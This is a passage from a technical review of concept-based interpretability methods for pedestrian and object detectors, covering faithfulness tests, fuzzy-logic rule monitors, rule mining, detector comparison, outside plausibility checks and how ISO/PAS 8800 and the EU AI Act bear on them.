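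Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that the same thing happens in real networks. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps a trained network's layers, converts their activations into concept scores and trains a new classifier on those scores. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the researchers replaced the concept vectors with random directions. As the number of directions grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier that used the activations directly. Models with real concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random directions. Results were similar on three other datasets, including one of photographs of 200 bird species.

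The researchers also explain why fewer random directions than channels can be enough. If the activations vary along only $m$ independent directions, $m$ random measurements almost always determine them completely. For a layer with 2,048 channels whose activations vary along only 50 independent directions, 50 random "concepts" would be enough, and the new classifier could learn to recover the original activations from them.

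To see what a trained classifier obscures, one experiment compared it with a fixed rule that assigns the right class whenever the concept scores are right. The experiment used generated images of coloured, textured shapes in 36 classes.

| Examples used to fit the concepts | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task, correct labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
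| Images from the task, 25% random label errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Visually different images, correct labels | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Images from the task, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Images from the task, labels from the detector Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every case, even where the fixed rule did little better than guessing (0.03). The last row also shows that an average concept accuracy of 0.85 can be misleading. Most concepts are absent from any one image, so a model can often be right by predicting "no", but the fixed rule works only if the shape, colour and texture are all correct.

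Random label errors did little harm because they largely cancel out during fitting. Systematic errors, such as labelling every picture of water "boat", do not cancel out.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a warning sign for concept vectors fitted on images that look different from the task images. It needs no concept labels for the task. The analyst trains a classifier to tell the concept examples from the task images by their activations. The easier they are to tell apart, the less likely the concept vectors are to work on the task. This measure had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy on the generated images, and more than 0.85 on the bird photographs. An engineer could apply the same check to vectors fitted on collages and intended for street scenes.

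### How faithful are mined explanations?

A set of concepts can be complete even if the explanation shown to a person does not account for the output. Kumar and Ahuja's method, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), therefore uses only what the person sees. It multiplies the amount of each concept by its stated importance for a class, adds up the products and compares the sum with the network's actual score. It measures the error over all classes, not only the predicted one.

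SURF was first tested on a ResNet50 that classified pictures of objects. The test used the weights of the network's last layer as a perfect explanation, then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally replaced the concept vectors too. SURF's error in the class probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.000 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importances and 0.883 when the concept vectors were also random. The measure from the ICE study still gave a perfect result with random importances, because its calculation does not include them. One version of the measure used with ConceptSHAP, another mining method, did even worse. Its reconstruction agreed with the network's top class for 9% of images with the perfect explanation and for 98% with the fully random one.

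Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven mining methods on the same network, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Same top class as the network | Error in the class probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |

An explanation can identify the network's top class and still get the probabilities badly wrong. If the network gives "helicopter" a probability of 0.95 and the explanation gives it 0.32, with the rest spread over other classes, the top class is the same but the probability for "helicopter" is off by 0.63.

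For a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's explanations were off by an average of 3.7 years, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful.

This conclusion is fair for explanations meant to account for all the class scores, but the test puts some methods at a disadvantage. ICE and CRAFT find the concepts for each class using only images of that class, but SURF also applies them to images of every other class. CRAFT's importances are shares of variance, which cannot be negative and were not meant to be weights in a sum. SURF works only at the last layer, so it cannot assess a "leg" vector in the middle of a detector's backbone. Because it changes nothing in the network, it measures how well an explanation predicts the output, but not whether removing the concept would change the output.

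### Which tests cover detectors

Studies have measured decodability in several detectors, including YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN, SSD and Mask R-CNN. Mikriukov and colleagues used gradients to measure YOLOv5's sensitivity to concept vectors. Dreyer and colleagues switched off channels in YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, and Heydari and colleagues did the same in a larger network related to YOLOv6.

Evidence from edited images is much weaker. The frisbee result comes from one photograph. Dreyer et al. and Schwalbe et al. changed image backgrounds, but they measured the effect on channel relevance and on concept models, not whether the detectors still found the objects.

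Researchers appear to have run the other tests only on classifiers or other networks that do not detect objects. These tests include comparing the network with an untrained one, removing a fitted concept direction, measuring the causal concept effect over a whole dataset, and measuring completeness and faithfulness.

Most of these tests could be adapted to detectors. To remove "leg" from one pedestrian, an analyst could apply the projection formula at every position inside that person's box, run the remaining layers and record the new score of the same raw box. Because detectors combine several scales, the analyst would have to remove the "leg" direction from each branch that can affect the box. Repeating the removal on cars and traffic lights would show how much of the drop in score comes from general damage. Completeness is harder to adapt because a detector outputs thousands of boxes with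 coordinates, but an analyst could start with the person scores of boxes that match real people.

### When decodability is enough

An analyst doesn't always need to know whether the network uses a concept. A detector cannot react to a difference that its activations do not contain. Suppose no concept model can tell wheelchair users from other pedestrians at any layer, but one trained on the same images and labels can do so on another network. The detector then probably needs different training data, and an intervention would add little because there is nothing to remove or switch off.

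*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) fits separate concept models for objects at different distances to measure how well each network represents a concept as the object gets further away.

A linear concept model can fail even when the information is present, as it did in the middle layers of the counting networks. An analyst looking for missing knowledge should therefore also try a more flexible concept model. Its success would be only weak evidence of what the network had learned, but if it also fails with enough examples, the information is more likely to be missing.

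A positive result is also useful, although it supports a weaker claim than some studies make. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) treats a successful concept model as evidence that the network has learned the concept, which is reasonable only if the concept model does clearly worse on an untrained network. An engineer who wants to improve a detector may not need to know where the information came from. When a detector misses wheelchair users, retraining the head may be enough if the backbone already distinguishes them, but is unlikely to help if it does not.

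## Using concept vectors to check a detector against requirements

Engineers state requirements for a pedestrian detector in words, such as "limbs belong to a person", but the detector outputs only boxes, classes and scores. Concept models can add the missing information, such as where the limbs are. Schwalbe's size test on Mask R-CNN checked whether one vector per body part works for people at different distances. Many checks against requirements work whether or not the detector uses legs to find people. If a concept model finds a leg where the detector reports no person, at least one of them is probably wrong.

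### Scoring a rule

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Concept Embeddings for Fuzzy Logic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, turn such requirements into scores with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. Their main rule is that a pixel showing a body part must belong to a person. If $a_p$ is the degree to which pixel $p$ shows a body part and $b_p$ the degree to which it belongs to a detected person, the truth of the rule at that pixel is

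$$T(p) = (\text{not } a_p) \text{ or } b_p = 1 - a_p + a_p b_p$$

The value $a_p$ combines the masks of the concept models for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. The value $b_p$ is the detector's score for the person box containing pixel $p$, or 0 if no box contains it. Where masks or boxes overlap, "or" combines their values $x$ and $y$ into $x + y - xy$.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.7 for "leg" and 0.4 for "ankle", and lies in a person box with a score of 0.2. Then $a_p = 0.7 + 0.4 - 0.28 = 0.82$, and the truth of the rule is $1 - 0.82 + 0.82 \times 0.2 = 0.344$. The alarm value is 1 minus this, or 0.656. If the box had a score of 0.9, the alarm value would be 0.082.

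These formulas belong to product logic. Other fuzzy logics define "or" differently and give different alarms for the same pixel:

| Logic | Body part | Truth of the rule | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.82 | 0.344 | 0.656 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Gödel | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary yes-or-no, cut-off 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The definition of "if … then" matters more. A common alternative in product logic divides $b_p$ by $a_p$ and caps the result at 1. On an empty stretch of road with $a_p = 0.01$ and $b_p = 0.001$, this gives a truth value of 0.1 and a strong alarm, although neither model detects anything. The formula above gives 0.99. In preliminary tests, the division caused many false alarms, so Schwalbe and colleagues rejected it.

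An image's consistency score is the average truth over all its pixels. If 200 of 10,000 pixels have a truth of 0.344 and the rest have a truth of 1, the score is 0.987, even though the detector may have missed a whole pedestrian. Small differences near 1 can therefore be important.

### How many errors the rule finds

Schwalbe and colleagues tested the rule on Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, using COCO's validation images. The average consistency score was 0.991 for Mask R-CNN and 0.977 for EfficientDet, so the rule violations were about two and a half times as large in EfficientDet.

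To flag whole images, they averaged the alarm over every window of 33 by 33 pixels, roughly the height of a head, and took the highest average. An image counted as faulty if missed people filled at least half of such a window. It could also count as faulty if a box was much too short.

The table gives results for product logic with calibrated concept models, whose outputs Schwalbe and colleagues had adjusted to match actual probabilities more closely. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

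| Measure | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for pixels | 0.834 | 0.847 |
| AUC for images | 0.632 | 0.696 |
| F1 for images, alarm threshold 0.5 | 0.243 | 0.523 |
| F1 for images, best threshold | 0.465 | 0.753 |
| F1 if every image raised an alarm | 0.43 | about 0.74 |

The last row is calculated from the share of faulty images. Schwalbe and colleagues give this share as 27.7%, which fits the Mask R-CNN scores, but the EfficientDet scores imply a share of nearly 60%. With the best threshold, the rule's F1 is only slightly higher than that of an alarm on every image.

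Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that a single rule uncovers a substantial proportion of detection errors. They report that the EfficientDet monitor can find at least 98% of faulty images with a precision of at least 0.60, although an alarm on every image would find all of them with a precision of nearly 0.60. The monitor is more useful with a strict threshold, at which at least 95% of its alarms can be correct, but it may then find only about a tenth of the faulty images. This would be better for finding examples for an engineer to study than for detecting a car's mistakes as they happen.

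Fuzzy logic raised the F1 score for EfficientDet from 0.41 to 0.52 with a threshold of 0.5, but only from 0.749 to 0.753 with the best threshold. It is therefore mainly useful when there is no suitable data for choosing a threshold.

The lowest-scoring images did reveal patterns. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small when an obstacle split the view of a person into separate parts, and it seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. An engineer can respond by adding similar images to the training data.

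A second rule requires every detected person to have a body part, and is used to find boxes around things that are not people. Its AUC was 0.93 for Mask R-CNN and 0.985 for EfficientDet, but the best F1 scores were only 0.25 and 0.08. False boxes made up only 1.6% and 0.03% of the total, so even a small rate of false alarms among the correct boxes produces more false alarms than there are errors to find.

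### Learning the rules from the network

An engineer can also start from a network's answers and look for the rule that best describes them. Rabold and colleagues did this for three classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, which they had trained to tell normal faces from faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places.

Concept models first produced masks for eyes, nose and mouth. For the nose and mouth, the method took the centre of the largest marked region as the position, and for the eyes it took the centres of the two largest regions. It then recorded which parts were above or to the left of others. This turned each image into a list of facts, such as "the nose is above the mouth".

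A program called Aleph searched for rules that covered the images the network had accepted as faces and excluded those it had rejected. It starts from one accepted image, writes down the most specific rule that fits it, looks for a more general version, and repeats this for accepted images that the rule doesn't yet cover. Rabold and colleagues gave it 100 images, chosen because the network's scores for them were closest to the boundary between the classes. For VGG16, it found this rule:

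$$\text{face} \leftarrow \text{nose above mouth, and some part above the nose}$$

On 1,998 test images, the rules gave the same answer as the network 99.60% of the time for VGG16, 99.05% for AlexNet and 99.75% for ResNeXt-50. This agreement is weak evidence that the rules describe how the networks reached their answers. All three networks were more than 99% accurate, so any correct definition of the task would agree with them about as often. The VGG16 rule amounts to such a definition, because if two eyes, a nose and a mouth can only swap places, a normal face is the only arrangement that satisfies it.

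A better test would use an image for which the rule and the task disagree. For example, a face with one eye in the right place and the other on the chin satisfies the rule but is not normal. If VGG16 rejected it, the rule would be incomplete.

Rabold and colleagues also caution that the chosen concepts may not match the features the network relies on. The method would be harder to apply to street scenes because it assumes one nose, one mouth and two eyes per image, while a street scene can contain any number of legs.

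### Comparing detectors

A manufacturer that replaces one detector with another may want to know whether the new one represents the same concepts, and in which layer. It cannot compare the concept vectors directly, because the layers of two networks have different channels and often different numbers of them. *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) instead compares how the vectors respond to the same test images.

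Their first measure uses concepts mined with ICE. For concept $i$ in one layer and concept $j$ in another, it averages the overlap of the two masks over $N$ images:

$$\mathrm{UCS}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathrm{IoU}(M_i^k, M_j^k)$$

The second measure uses fitted concept vectors. For each layer, it calculates the cosine similarity between the concept vector and each test image's activations, then correlates the two detectors' lists of similarities. If three images have similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in one detector and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 in the other, the correlation is 1, because the differences between images in the second list are exactly twice those in the first. The final score is the average over several concepts.

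Mikriukov and colleagues applied both measures to YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN, all trained on COCO. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, they found a layer in each detector where the same five concepts appeared: hair, upper face, lower face, neck and background. On the more varied COCO photographs, they extracted ten concepts per layer but found clear counterparts for only some, including legs, heads and background.

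With the second measure, layers at the same relative depth were usually the most similar, even if one backbone had many more layers than the other. An engineer who has fitted a concept vector for "leg" halfway through one backbone could therefore start looking halfway through the next. Faster R-CNN was an exception because its backbone, MobileNetV3, had two groups of layers, one near the beginning and one in the middle, that resembled the same layers in the other detectors.

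Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that different detectors learn similar concepts. Their results support this for a few simple concepts, but the evidence has weaknesses. The researchers chose the matching layers for the portraits because those layers were the most similar. Portraits also tend to have the hair at the top and the neck at the bottom, so masks could overlap largely because of their position. The correlations may partly reflect how much of each image shows a person rather than legs or heads specifically. A control with untrained networks would be useful too.

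### Checking the boxes from outside

*Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs only the image and the detector's boxes, whereas all the methods above read a network's activations. It cuts out each box and passes it to a separate concept bottleneck model. This small classifier scores the crop for five parts of a person (head, arm, torso, leg and hand) and five of a car (wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate), then uses these scores to classify the object. If its class differs from the detector's, the system raises an alarm.

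On Broden images, the first version of the classifier recognised people with 89.3% accuracy, but fog, noise, blur and similar disturbances reduced this to about 35% or less. Keser and colleagues therefore added a first layer that turns the crop into a map of edges and removes most effects of colour and lighting. Accuracy on undisturbed images fell to 87.4%, but accuracy on disturbed images rose to between 65% and 86%.

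They then tested the method on YOLOv5 with COCO and on SqueezeDet with KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. A box counted as false if its IoU with the labelled object was below 0.5, or below 0.7 for cars in KITTI. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of false boxes that raised an alarm.

| Detector | Object | Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
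| YOLOv5 | Person | Trained on Broden only | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| YOLOv5 | Car | Trained on Broden only | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| SqueezeDet | Pedestrian | Trained on Broden only | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| SqueezeDet | Pedestrian | Also trained on SqueezeDet's errors | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| SqueezeDet | Car | Trained on Broden only | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| SqueezeDet | Car | Also trained on SqueezeDet's errors | 0.81 | 0.56 |

Without further training, the check missed nearly all false boxes. However, Keser and colleagues examined more than 50 apparent false positives from YOLOv5 that the check had missed, and found that most were due to missing or inaccurate labels.

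Training on SqueezeDet's errors helped a great deal, but it made the classifier depend on the detector, which removed part of the method's advantage. The classifier may now need retraining whenever the detector changes. The high recall for pedestrians is also hard to judge without knowing what share of the boxes were false. If 70% were false, raising an alarm on every box would give a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1.

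The outside check and the body-part rule find different errors. The outside check needs a box to cut out, so it cannot find a missed pedestrian. The body-part rule can find one only if the detector's own activations still reveal a body part. If the backbone barely responds to a person in dark clothing at night, the concept model will probably miss that person too, and the rule will raise no alarm. A separate classifier can also fail, but its failures are less likely to have the same cause as the detector's.

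### What standards and law ask for

Schwalbe and Schels write in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* that neural networks are prone to systematic faults that the methods recommended in ISO 26262 do not easily detect. A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024), extends ISO 26262 to AI. It also extends ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is not good enough for the situation.

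ISO/PAS 8800 gives principles for a project-specific assurance argument, a reasoned case, supported by evidence, that the AI in a particular vehicle is safe enough. It does not set a pass mark for detectors. Its introduction explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements. It has chapters on safety requirements, data, testing, safety analysis and measures during operation. None of its headings mentions concept analysis, and ISO's summary says the document does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. A manufacturer can include concept-based results in its argument but has to explain why they are relevant.

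The EU AI Act affects cars mostly indirectly. Section B of the Act's Annex I, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the two main regulations on vehicle approval. Under *Article 2*, only a handful of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in products covered by that section. One of these is *Article 109*, which in the European Commission's text requires detailed approval rules for AI safety components in vehicles to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The Commission summarises these requirements as covering data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The requirements do not name concept analysis either.

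The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system now qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Being part of a regulated product is not enough. A pedestrian detector for emergency braking would probably qualify, but one that only makes parking more convenient probably would not.

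### What a passed or failed rule can support

Schwalbe's thesis proposes a template for a safety argument that covers three main types of error: poor generalisation to new images, lack of robustness, and faulty internal representations or logic. Concept-based rules mainly provide evidence about the third type. The strength of that evidence depends on the concept model.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 100 of 1,000 images, and the concept model finds a body part of the missed person in 60 of these. Suppose the concept model also mistakes a lamp post or a dog's leg for a human body part in 90 of the other 900 images.

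| | Pedestrian missed | No pedestrian missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fails | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Rule passes | 40 | 810 | 850 |

Only 40% of the images that fail the rule contain a missed pedestrian. A failure is therefore a good reason to look at an image but does not prove that the detector made a mistake. Among the images that pass, 4.7% still contain a missed pedestrian, compared with 10% of all images. In this example, a pass roughly halves the risk of a miss, which is useful but far from showing that the detector is safe.

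The 60% figure is critical and easy to overestimate. A concept model may find legs on 90% of all pedestrians but on far fewer of those the detector misses, because the concept model and the detector depend on the same activations. The analyst should measure the concept model's recall on missed pedestrians, with separate measurements for distant people and unfamiliar backgrounds, since concept vectors can also depend on the background.

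A detector can also get a high consistency score without the rule being tested. If every concept mask is empty, $a_p$ is 0 everywhere and the score is 1, so a detector with poor internal representations could score better than one with good ones. This probably does not explain Mask R-CNN's higher score, because its concept models were also more accurate than EfficientDet's. Reports of a consistency score should still include the number of images in which the concept model found a body part.

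The detector's boxes can also hide errors. If the detector misses a child who stands inside a detected adult's box, every pixel of the child already counts as part of a person, so the rule is satisfied. Matching body parts to individual people would avoid this, but it would require concept models that can distinguish individual people.

Similar doubts apply to deliberate attacks on a rule. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose searching for tiny changes to an image that make a network violate a concept-based rule. Such a change may cause an error only in the concept model and leave the detector's boxes unchanged. Before treating the violation as a fault in the detector, the analyst should check whether the detector's output has changed and whether the body part is still visible to a person.

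The rule itself can also be wrong. Schwalbe and colleagues warn that assumptions about anatomy could lead to unfair safety guarantees. For instance, a rule that every person has visible legs would raise alarms for correctly detected wheelchair users whose legs are under a blanket. If the car discarded boxes that violated the rule, the check would make the detector less safe for these wheelchair users.
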